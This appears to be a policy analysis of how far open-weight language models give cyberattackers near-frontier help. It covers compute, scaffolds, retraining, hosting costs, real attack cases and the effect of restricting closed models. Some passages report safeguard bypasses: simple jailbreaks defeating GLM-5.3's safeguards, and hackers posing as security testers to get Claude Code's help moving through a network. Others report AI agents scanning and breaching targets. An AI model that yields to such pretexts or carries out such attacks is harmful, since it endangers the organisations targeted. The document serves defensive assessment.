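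### More computing per attempt

The simplest addition is to let the model try again. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested an open model of 32 billion parameters on problems from a hacking competition for high-school students. The model solved 58% in a single attempt. With eight hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, they raised that rate by more than 40%, to at least 81%, at an estimated computing cost of less than $36. The best use of the money was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, rather than simply repeat the attempt.

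The gains from repetition shrink quickly. Wei and colleagues note that the share of problems solved within *k* attempts often follows a curve of this form, where *a* and *b* are positive constants:

$$P(k) \approx e^{-a k^{-b}}$$

Suppose a model solves 58% of problems on its first attempt and *b* is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. It would solve 76% within 4 attempts, 87% within 16 and 93% within 64. The first fourfold increase in computing adds 18 percentage points, and the third adds 6.

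Wallace, Watkins and colleagues studied gpt-oss before OpenAI released it, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). By extending a fitted curve, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level competition challenges. They thought a well-funded attacker might make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

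More computing doesn't necessarily bring open-weight models closer to closed ones. In the exploit-writing results on Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, raising the time limit from two hours to six increased GLM-5.3's successes from 105 to 130, or 24%. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 216 to 293 and Claude Fable 5 from 181 to 247, both about 36%. The comparison is rough because Z.ai probably didn't measure the closed models itself. But it is consistent with AISI's finding that each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when the token limit was raised twentyfold. An attacker who spends more on computing still gets a more capable assistant, even if open-weight models remain as far behind closed ones.

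### A better scaffold

The choice of scaffold can change a score by as much as months of model development. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, compares results on a general test of command-line work. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 76.4% depending on the scaffold, and GPT-5, which is six months older, scored between 33.9% and 49.6%. These are observational comparisons, so other differences between the runs may have contributed. Even the best scaffold did not make up for GPT-5's age, since its highest score was below Opus 4.6's lowest.

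#### Nine of nine, or none of nine

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tested how much a scaffold could help a very weak model find software flaws. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Their full system, which also included pattern-matching rules, test inputs written by experts and a tool that detects memory errors, found all nine flaws in about four minutes. When they turned off the expert-made parts, the model triggered none of the flaws and identified the faulty line for only two.

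The experiment is good evidence that an evaluator can mistake the abilities of a scaffold, the software around a model, for the model's own. But it doesn't show that a scaffold can turn a weak model into a strong one. Conventional techniques accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and the only flaw credited to the model's reading of the code was one that another component had already found. Riegler and colleagues had also revised the system over five versions while testing it on the same nine flaws. They don't claim that the system matters more than the model, because they never varied the model's size. If a laptop model can find every flaw with the right scaffold, restricting access to the strongest models achieves less than it seems to.

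The other reading is that expertise remains scarce. Most attackers could not build the full system, so the zero-of-nine result applies to them. Riegler and colleagues accept this for the typical attacker, but not for states or organised criminal groups, which can hire the expertise. They add that anyone can use a scaffold once somebody has published it.

The second reading is more convincing for a model this small. It is less reassuring for GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3, which can already do a lot in a plain scaffold. For those models, the main question is how long the expertise needed to build a better scaffold will stay scarce.

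#### How scarce the expertise is

A good scaffold can take a lot of work. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes one for finding flaws in commercial software without its source code. The main program has 19,900 lines of code and the supporting tools have 8,700. Its builders found 39 previously unknown flaws with it and earned $203,000 in bounties. General-purpose agents were nearly as good at finding flaws but struggled to prove the flaws were real. Those agents became competitive at that too when the researchers gave them the supporting tools. One team's expertise can therefore help many others if the team publishes its tools or someone steals them.

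A good scaffold may also leave the model with less to do, which makes it easier to replace a closed model with an open-weight one. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a scaffold for checking the security of AI agents that gives the model a map of the program with possible weaknesses marked. The scaffold found an average of 7.2 confirmed flaws per run in Aider, a coding assistant, and found 7 with GLM-5.2. This is a single target, but the result is similar to Tencent's, whose security system helped GLM-5.2 score higher than newer closed models on CyberGym.

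Researchers have also begun to automate the design of scaffolds. In *MetaVul* (2026), an AI agent repeatedly proposes and tests new scaffolds for detecting flaws, and the researchers then try the best ones on unseen data and a second model. Wei and colleagues found that even their 32-billion-parameter model could design a better procedure for itself, although the results varied a lot between versions.

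In a much larger example, AgentFlow's creators used an open-weight model and an automated search for better scaffolds to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, according to Riegler and colleagues. The browser's developer confirmed all ten, and two were critical sandbox escapes. The search used 192 processors for seven days, or 32,256 processor-hours. At the $4.50 per processor-hour implied by Wei and colleagues' estimate, that would cost about $145,000. The actual cost depends on the type of processor, but the sum is small for a state and affordable for a successful criminal group. The search replaces some of the scaffold designer's work with computing, though someone still has to build and supervise it.

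### Further training

GLM-5.3 is the clearest evidence of how much further training can add. Its results on both exploit-writing tests were more than double those of GLM-5.2. Z.ai says the two models share the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the training a developer does after a model has learned from a very large body of text.

This is a natural experiment, because the base model stayed the same while the later training changed. It is imperfect, since Z.ai may have tested the two models in different scaffolds and hasn't said how much the extra training cost. But the improvement is large enough to show that GLM-5.2 scored far below what its base model could support.

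Much of the improvement was not specific to hacking. The model's score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, and from 19.4 to 42.5 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai trained the model in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. Z.ai needed more of these than its staff could build, so AI agents built some, and a separate AI grader checked that each task was solvable. Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than Z.ai had intended.

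Earlier controlled studies found smaller effects. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges to find out how much an attacker could improve its hacking ability. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Other methods, such as training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added no more than four percentage points. Neither the original nor the retrained model completed a simulated network attack without hints.

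Wei and colleagues got a clearer improvement from much less training. After they retrained their model on only 33 of its own successful attempts, it did better on problems it hadn't seen. Training for twice as long made its solutions less varied, which reduced the benefit of repeated attempts. Their model was weaker than gpt-oss and the problems were easier, which may have left more room for a quick gain.

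The OpenAI study also helps explain why its result differs from Z.ai's. gpt-oss had already had extensive general training, and it never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Training on a few hundred hacking puzzles did little to fix these. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on long and varied tasks, which addresses them more directly. If this explanation is right, the scarce resource is a large supply of realistic tasks with reliable grading, which an attacker can't get just by collecting hacking problems.

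A state or a rival AI company could probably assemble such a supply. Most criminals would find it easier to wait. Within three months of GLM-5.2's release, the result of Z.ai's extra training was free for anyone to download.

GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page lists three retrained versions and 37 compressed ones, which need less memory. This suggests public users are more interested in making the model easier to run than in teaching it new skills. An attacker with a retrained version would have little reason to publish it, so the list is almost no help in estimating how many private ones exist.

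### The price of a run

Open-weight models can be very cheap to use through a hosted service. AISI paired models that had performed about equally well on narrow tasks. It estimated the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network, and the average cost of the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Model | 100-million-token run | Average narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|
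| First | Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | about $85 | $15.17 |
| First | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | $6.12 |
| Second | Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | about $85 | $12.50 |
| Second | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

These figures use the developers' list prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it did not pay these prices for them. V4-Pro also did much worse than Opus 4.5 on the simulated network, so an attacker who paid the low price of a V4-Pro run would not necessarily get the same result.

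At an average of $0.28 each, 367 attempts would cost about $103, so repeated attempts are affordable. Difficult problems would probably cost more, since the average covers only tasks the models solved every time.

But these prices are for renting from a host that may be able to record requests and close accounts. An attacker who wants to avoid this needs private hardware.

### The hardware for a private copy

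Saxe's estimate of eight H200s for GLM-5.2 should also hold for GLM-5.3, which is the same size. At one byte for each of its 753 billion parameters, the weights take up 753 gigabytes. Eight H200s have about 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 375 gigabytes for the other data needed to run the model.

Kimi K3 is much larger. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, reported that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and that its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, or half a byte per parameter. The weights alone would fill at least ten H200s, so in practice an attacker would need two servers with eight processors each.

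At $4.50 per processor-hour, renting one such server full-time would cost about $26,000 a month, and two would cost about $52,000. These estimates are rough because the hourly price is from 2025 and for a slightly older processor. For $26,000, an attacker could instead buy about 560 runs like AISI's, with 100 million tokens each, using GLM-5.2 at list price. Unless the attacker uses the model very heavily, private hosting therefore costs more, and the extra money buys secrecy. The cloud company would know who paid for the server but, unlike the host of an AI service, wouldn't normally handle the requests to the model.

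A much cheaper machine can also run these models, but slowly. noze reports that a program called colibri runs GLM-5.2 with about 25 gigabytes of memory, which many desktop computers have, by reading most of the model from disk as needed. noze gives no speed, but at one token per second, the 2.5 million tokens AISI allows for a single narrow task would take 29 days. Reusing earlier computation would shorten this, but an amateur with such a machine would still find the model too slow for a long attack or anything urgent.

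### The cost of checking false leads

For finding flaws, the model may be a small part of the total cost. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, separate the cost of producing possible findings from the cost of checking them. If *g* is the cost of generating one possible finding, *v* is the cost of checking it, and π is the share that turn out to be real, then each real finding costs

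$$C = \frac{g + v}{\pi}$$

Suppose a possible finding costs $1 to generate, and a specialist paid $100 an hour takes half an hour to check it. CyberGym reports a search in which only 9 of 759 raw crashes led to a confirmed new flaw. At that rate, each confirmed new flaw would cost about $4,300. Generating the findings for free would save only 2% of this, while doubling the share that lead to such flaws would halve the cost.

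Current models in a good scaffold may produce far fewer false leads. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compares 24 configurations in one scaffold. The share of reported security flaws that were false ranged from 5.5% to 34.5% across configurations, and an update of DeepSeek's V4 Pro had the lowest rate. At these rates, a real finding in the same example would cost between $54 and $78. The comparison with CyberGym exaggerates the improvement, because a finished report has already passed checks that a raw crash has not. A model can also keep its false-report rate low by reporting only obvious flaws.

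Pesoli and colleagues built their model for defenders, who, unlike attackers, also have to repair the flaws they find. Checking may also be cheaper for attackers, since Wei and colleagues point out that a hacking attempt often gives a clear sign of success, which a program can check. But not every real flaw is exploitable. If one in ten is, finding an exploitable flaw costs at least ten times as much as finding a real one, before the work of showing that it can be exploited. Someone who can recognise promising leads quickly therefore has a large advantage over an amateur with the same model.

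### Who can own the floor

A leading state service can run the largest open-weight models privately, hire people to build scaffolds for them, and probably afford extensive further training. Published scores are therefore likely to understate what it can do with open-weight models, even if it has no model of its own.

A well-funded criminal group can probably run a private copy of GLM-5.3 on hardware it buys or rents. It can also use published scaffolds and pay for more attempts, but training on Z.ai's scale is likely to be too expensive and difficult. It can get most of the benefit of such training by replacing its model whenever a better one is released.

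A lone amateur will mostly have to rent a model from a hosted service or settle for a smaller or slower one. Renting gives the amateur much the same model, but not private hardware, the expertise to build a scaffold or the judgment to discard false leads. The host may also notice the attack, although a customer banned by one host can try another.

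## What attackers have been observed using

Only reports of real attacks can show whether the groups that can afford a private copy of a strong open-weight model actually run one. Investigators have caught several attackers using DeepSeek's models. Other attackers used Claude or ChatGPT, and in one widely reported case the investigators did not name the model.

### DeepSeek in an attack framework

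The most detailed account comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In July 2026, the team described a Chinese-speaking hacker who connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source scaffold, and sent the resulting agent instructions through the messaging app Telegram.

Unit 42 could identify the model because the agent, in response to a Telegram command, started a file server in the hacker's home directory. This put the hacker's settings, access keys, target lists and session logs on the open internet.

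In one session on 7 May, the agent found 84 installations of an AI development tool and identified one with a known flaw, but the target's settings blocked the attack. The agent then compared ten product families and chose a popular workflow tool with published exploit code. It sampled about 100 of 25,209 installations in China, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit also needed a web form that anyone could submit without logging in, and the agent found none.

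The agent's runs therefore breached no targets. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. These 14 successes are about 3% of the more than 460 targets the hacker and the agent tried, although there may have been more, because a target list was deleted. Unit 42 argues that the agent failed narrowly, since targets with weaker settings would have let it in. But checking those settings is part of choosing a target, and the agent noticed the login problem only after it had started probing.

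The agent sent its requests to DeepSeek's own service, so the hacker didn't get the secrecy of running a private copy. Unit 42 thinks the hacker chose DeepSeek because it was permissive. A closed model with equally weak safeguards would have worked just as well.

Closed models may also have contributed to the attacks that worked. The hacker had given OpenAI's programming tool Codex full access to directories used for developing exploits, and Unit 42 noticed that these directories corresponded to successful campaigns. Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations, so it could not confirm what the tool did. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had disabled an account with a suspected link to the campaign.

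### State-affiliated groups and the doubling of attacks

According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs of several groups that work for or with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group, Grimfengxi, wrote exploit code with it. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that TeamT5 thinks was probably DeepSeek.

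TeamT5 can't always identify the model, and NDTV does not report whether the groups ran DeepSeek on their own machines. Its appeal lay partly in low running costs and the freedom to customise it, which suggests that some might have. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, also pointed to DeepSeek's weak guardrails, and said hackers wanted Western models too but had to work much harder to get round their safeguards.

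TeamT5 also found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malicious software. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. A group preparing a larger campaign might hire people, buy tools and adopt AI at the same time. Hacking also spikes during Chinese military drills and important political events in Taiwan, according to New Kerala's *China accelerates cyberwarfare against Taiwan* (2026). If TeamT5 learned of some attacks only because it obtained the hackers' logs, part of the increase may reflect better detection.

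General growth in attacks probably can't explain a doubling. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted only 6% more daily attacks on critical infrastructure in 2025 than in 2024, according to *China Hit Taiwan With 2.63 Million Cyberattacks Daily in 2025, Report Says* (Fang, 2026). The comparison is loose, though, because a count in the millions per day must consist mostly of automated probes, while TeamT5 was following particular groups.

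A stronger test would compare groups that adopted AI with similar groups that did not. Suppose the adopters went from 10 attacks a month to 21, while the others went from 10 to 15. The best estimate of AI's effect would then be 6 extra attacks a month, not 11. Such comparisons may become harder to make as attacks become harder to trace to a particular group. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its collection of malware. Uren expects such variety to make it much harder to tell which attacks belong to the same group.

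AI probably caused some of the increase. Unit 42 estimates that DeepSeek did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes, and TeamT5 says hackers now delegate this sort of routine work. But the analysis led to no break-ins, so the number of attacks may rise much faster than the number of successful ones.

### The attack on Taiwan's government

The case that sounds most like an attack with an open-weight model is weak evidence about which models attackers choose. The Israeli security company Dream found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files from an operation in which AI agents attacked a government in Asia. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* dates the attack to 1–4 July 2026 and reports that the agents compromised 85 sets of login details and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry later confirmed an AI-assisted attack from overseas.

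CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* says the hackers used "open-source artificial intelligence models". But the two products it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are scaffolds, and an open-source scaffold can run a closed model. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports eight open-source models. It also quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, who says that Dream documented up to eight agents working at once and did not identify the model. The claim about eight models probably comes from confusing agents with models.

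Hogue-Spears also found an inconsistency in Dream's report. Its summary says the attackers installed backdoors, but its description of the attack says a login check blocked the one they tried. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* notes that no other company has published a technical analysis of the archive. According to Ynetnews, the Taiwanese ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents, which makes the operation sound less autonomous than some headlines did.

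The agents relied on familiar weaknesses, such as passwords built from employee numbers and a system that accepted login tokens without checking their signatures. They also searched for unknown flaws in two public sample projects, but nothing they found led to a confirmed exploit on the live systems. The operation then spread to the government's IT suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, which the agents scanned in parallel. Dream says a system like this needs careful adjustment and coordination, so the hackers had considerable expertise of their own, whichever model they used.

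### Attackers who used closed models

Some attackers have used closed models despite the risk of losing their accounts. In September 2025, a Chinese state-backed group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code against 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention, although CyberScoop reports that researchers thought it still required significant human work.

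TeamT5 found that another group, Slime22, used Claude Code after breaking into a Taiwanese technology company. The hackers posed as an engineer running security tests and asked Claude to help them move from machine to machine. In tests on simulated networks, open-weight models have been less reliable at this kind of work, but it isn't clear from the logs whether that influenced the group's choice.

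Less sophisticated attackers use closed models too. According to an OALABS Research report described by Lawfare, one man used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. He carelessly edited his CV on the hacked computer he used to launch them. NDTV reports that a Chinese start-up of about ten people that sold hacking tools left thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive, where the security company CyCraft found them. Some showed the start-up's staff asking ChatGPT for help decrypting a think-tank employee's Signal messages.

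### Mixed models and stolen access

Attackers can use more than one kind of model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes exploit_agent, a system Google found on an exposed test server. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, the system could connect to both frontier models and models running locally. Without human involvement, it compared versions of popular web applications before and after each security patch, looked for the flaw the patch had fixed, and wrote and launched an exploit.

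This is close to what GLM-5.3 did with Firefox patches in Epoch AI's experiment, except that exploit_agent's operator used it on real websites, apparently French ones. The server also contained stolen data, so at least part of the operation had succeeded. How much we can learn about open-weight models from this case depends on which model did which work. A small local model might only have sorted through code changes while a frontier model wrote the exploits. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* explains that Google did not describe the attack as fully autonomous at every stage.

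Google's wider figures are harder to connect to any model. NTN24 reports that disclosures of flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Cases involving flaws previously unknown to the software's developer rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, and reached 22 in August. GLM-5.3 can explain little of this because its weights came out too late to affect most of that period.

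During "Black October", hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online after the developers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on the 21st. Google thinks language models probably wrote them. Defenders had to work out which were real while looking for evidence of attacks.

Other attackers steal access to a model. Google's incident-response unit, Mandiant, handled several cases in 2026 in which criminals broke into cloud accounts and used the victims' AI allowances. In some, the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in one day. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that criminals resell unauthorised access to high-performance models through underground services. Saxe had predicted that people with the right hardware would sell access to open-weight models, but the sellers in Google's report sell other people's access.

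Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) reports that the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Attackers trying to hijack it sent it their agent's full instructions. They wanted the agent to find targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Symantec did not run the instructions, so it did not test whether a model could carry them out.

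The thieves were looking for companies' paid accounts and for servers on which companies run models themselves. Someone who hijacks such a server can use an open-weight model without buying hardware or opening an account. The cost of private hardware may therefore exclude fewer attackers than it appears to, although few exposed servers are likely to be large enough to run GLM-5.3.

### Why private use rarely appears in reports

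PwC's *The dawn of AI-orchestrated cyberattacks* points out that Anthropic stopped GTG-1002 because the group used a model that Anthropic could monitor, and warns that attackers can move to privately hosted models. The victim might still detect an attack run on a privately hosted model, but would not necessarily learn which model the attackers had used.

A difference in detection can badly distort the apparent popularity of each kind of model. Let *s* be the share of AI-assisted attackers who run a model privately, *p* the chance that investigators discover a private attacker's model, and *c* the same chance for everyone else. The share of private use among reported cases is then

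$$\frac{sp}{sp + (1-s)c}$$

If half of these attackers run their models privately, and investigators identify 2% of the private models and 20% of the others, private use makes up only 9% of reported cases. These percentages are invented, since nobody knows the real detection rates.

The bias is smaller when investigators get hold of an attacker's own files, because these can reveal a private model as easily as a hosted one. Most of the detailed cases came to light this way:

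| Attacker | How investigators found out | Model | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's Chinese-speaking hacker | The agent's open file server | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| The group that attacked Taiwan | An online archive | Not identified | Not known |
| The operator of exploit_agent | An exposed test server | Several | Partly the attacker |
| The hacker in the OALABS report | Files on a hacked computer | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Closed providers |
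| CyCraft's start-up | A public shared drive | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic's monitoring | Claude | Anthropic |

In the five cases that didn't depend on a provider's monitoring, only exploit_agent's operator is known to have set up local models. This is modest evidence that running models privately was uncommon among careless attackers. Attackers who run private models are probably more careful with their files, so this sample probably underrepresents them. But even careful attackers make mistakes, as Unit 42's hacker did, who had emptied exploit directories and disabled conversation logs before the agent exposed everything else.

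Reports also take time to appear. The public learned of the Taiwan attack about six weeks after it began, and of Unit 42's May session in July. The start-up's latest screenshots were about six months old when NDTV published its report. When Lambert argued that little had changed, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for just over a month, so an attack using the model could easily have happened without yet being reported.

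The same applies to Kimi K3. In August, TeamT5 said it had recorded no incident involving the model and thought it was too expensive for hackers to run. Cost could plausibly deter attackers from running it privately, but the weights had been public for a few weeks at most, so TeamT5 had had little time to find an attacker using a private copy.

The lack of public reports is still some evidence that few attackers privately run strong open-weight models. Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that many do. They expect an 80% chance of seeing no clear public case so far if many do, and a 100% chance if few do. Seeing no case should then lower their estimate to 44% (0.4/0.9). The estimate should fall further as more time passes without a case, because attackers will have had more chances to make a mistake that exposes them.

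### Which attackers the evidence covers

State-affiliated Chinese groups use open-weight models, and TeamT5's scripts and logs are good evidence of this. The groups used DeepSeek for skilled work such as writing exploits, as well as for routine tasks. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) also found China-aligned groups improving exploits and building malware with generative AI. But TeamT5 described the AI these hackers used as far less capable than the leading American models. None of the cases shows a state group privately running GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

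Palo Alto Networks' chief information officer went further in Toyo Keizai's *弓矢で機関銃には勝てない…一瞬でデータ流出するサイバー攻撃の脅威*, saying that states and criminal groups were retraining open-weight models without restriction and turning them into powerful weapons. His statement isn't proof that they have done so, because the company sells defences against such attacks and the hacker its researchers documented was a customer of DeepSeek's hosted service.

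The evidence that criminals use strong open-weight models is weak. Press accounts of the Vals test report that most criminals still use older, weaker models, and the market in stolen access shows that some want expensive closed ones. The evidence for lone amateurs is weaker still, since the clearest example, the hacker in the OALABS report, used Claude and GPT. Lawfare concludes that open-weight models speed up the work of expert users but can't yet run whole campaigns on request.

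The claim that attackers could get strong help from open-weight models also has support beyond these cases. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, but the result is consistent with what TeamT5 says about how Chinese and Western guardrails differ. An attacker who can rent GLM-5.3 may therefore need little skill to get past its safeguards.

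Whether a developer should assume that attackers have this help depends partly on how easily attackers could start using it. The hacker Unit 42 described had already configured Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models in a second tool, apparently to compare them. A state group that has built its scaffold around DeepSeek could probably switch to a stronger open-weight model in days, long before a developer could redesign its defences. Developers therefore have good reason to assume that state-level attackers have this help now, even without a confirmed case. For amateurs, the assumption depends on what they can rent or steal, and they may be just as likely to get this help from a closed model.

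## What restricting access to closed models still achieves

Even if attackers can download near-frontier help, a developer can still improve security by restricting access to its own models. Restrictions can't remove a capability that is already in open weights, but they can delay the spread of anything stronger. During the delay, fewer people have the strongest tools, selected defenders can use them first, and the provider can watch for misuse. How much the delay helps depends on who it holds back.

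### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) formally models a developer's choice between restricting and releasing an AI model that helps both attackers and defenders. The developer can keep the model under controlled access, give it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, or publish the weights at once, with or without safeguards.

Restricting access to a closed model affects three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state services, can get around the restrictions. They might steal the weights, distil the hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use another developer's release. Opportunistic attackers mostly lack these options, so their numbers depend on how cheap and easy public access is. Defenders range from large companies to volunteer maintainers, and many also lack these options.

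Commey gives sophisticated attackers and defenders each a rate λ at which they obtain an adequate substitute, so their average wait is 1/λ. If a group has several independent routes, their rates add up. The chance that a member of the group has a substitute by time *t* is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

The table applies this formula to all three groups. The average waits are invented for illustration.

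| Group | Average wait | Have a substitute after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| State services | 3 months | 86% | 98% |
| Ordinary defenders | 12 months | 39% | 63% |
| Amateur attackers | 36 months | 15% | 28% |

With these numbers, withholding still denies the capability to 85% of the amateurs after six months, but to only 14% of the state services. It also denies it to 61% of the defenders, whom it is meant to protect. Commey proves more generally that when a capability is withheld, whichever group finds substitutes faster, sophisticated attackers or defenders, has more access to it over time.

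This result doesn't show that the developer should publish the weights. Publishing them might give amateurs a capability they couldn't otherwise get, and nobody can reverse it. Commey compared the four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 18% of them, and in 38% of those with the most opportunistic misuse. Open weights with safeguards were best most often, in 44%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. The share for controlled access rose to 32% with wider ranges and fell to 8% with narrower ones.

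The model assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. This is an important weakness for the question of a capability floor, because an open-weight release reaches both on the same day, and the advantage then goes to whoever uses the weights sooner. Commey examines this in an extension where both groups receive the weights together but take different amounts of time to use them. Under the baseline assumptions, publishing immediately is better than giving selected defenders a head start only if defenders can use the weights effectively sooner than sophisticated attackers can.

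### Getting a model and using it

Commey separates three quantities that people often treat as one. The first is the lag between releases, which AISI put at four to seven months. The second is substitution time, which is how long a particular attacker or defender needs to get a working substitute by any route. The third is deployment, which is when someone carries out an attack or installs a protection.

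An attacker who is denied a closed model can take longer to replace it than open-weight models take to catch up. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 processors. The weights would fit on far fewer, but a small organisation would still need hardware, money and staff before it could use them privately. A criminal can also get the capability much sooner than open-weight models catch up, by buying a stolen account for the closed model itself.

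Defenders also need time to turn a model into protection. They have to check that a reported flaw is real, write a fix, test it and get it onto the affected machines. A head start is therefore useful only if defenders finish this work before attackers get a substitute and before the head start ends. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the head start lasts for time τ, the chance of this is

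$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Against the state services in the table, deploying protection faster helps defenders far more than a longer head start does. These attackers wait three months on average for a substitute. If defenders need six months on average to deploy protection, a six-month head start succeeds 32% of the time. Extending the head start to two years raises the chance only to 33%, because most of these attackers will have found a substitute long before then. Cutting the average deployment time to two months raises the chance to 60%, even with a six-month head start.

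A very short delay achieves little by this measure. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, until 25 August 2026. On the same three- and six-month averages, selected defenders given the model during those two weeks would have had about a 7% chance of deploying protection first. Z.ai used the time to work on its safeguards instead, but simple techniques still got past them in most of the tests by Anthropic's researchers, so the delay probably did little to stop determined attackers. It did give everyone notice that a stronger open-weight model was coming.

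### How long Mythos Preview stayed exclusive

The best-documented attempt to give defenders a longer head start is Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's reason was that similar capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

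Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor said open-weight models left defenders "something like six months", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In June 2026, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 200 partners and predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

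At least one rival was much faster. SC Media reported within weeks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, although OpenAI limited access to the model's strongest cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3's weights became available for anyone to download 20 weeks after the Glasswing announcement. Whether that release ended the head start depends on what an attacker needed. GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, but it scored below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index. An attacker who needed an exploit for a known browser flaw may therefore have waited less than five months, while one who needed everything Mythos Preview could do had to wait longer.

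### What defenders did with the time

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tested whether companies with access to Mythos Preview disclosed more flaws in their software. The 13 companies in the study were the 12 launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May. Using data from October 2025 to September 2026, Mosk compared the change in their disclosures after they gained access with the change over the same period at 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules barred from using any of its models.

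Disclosures by the Glasswing companies rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per company per month. High-impact flaws rose the most, so the companies were not just publishing more trivial ones. The increase was about 40% relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. That comparison stops in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June. The shorter period probably explains part of the difference, since the increase relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later.

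#### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic chose companies that were already among the largest software producers, so a general push for better security at such companies could be mistaken for an effect of Mythos Preview. Mosk has some good evidence against this. The two groups' disclosures did not diverge by a statistically significant amount before the partners got early access in March, and Mosk found no effect when using a false launch date a year earlier. Allowing the Glasswing companies to follow their own long-term trend reduced the estimate only to about 99%.

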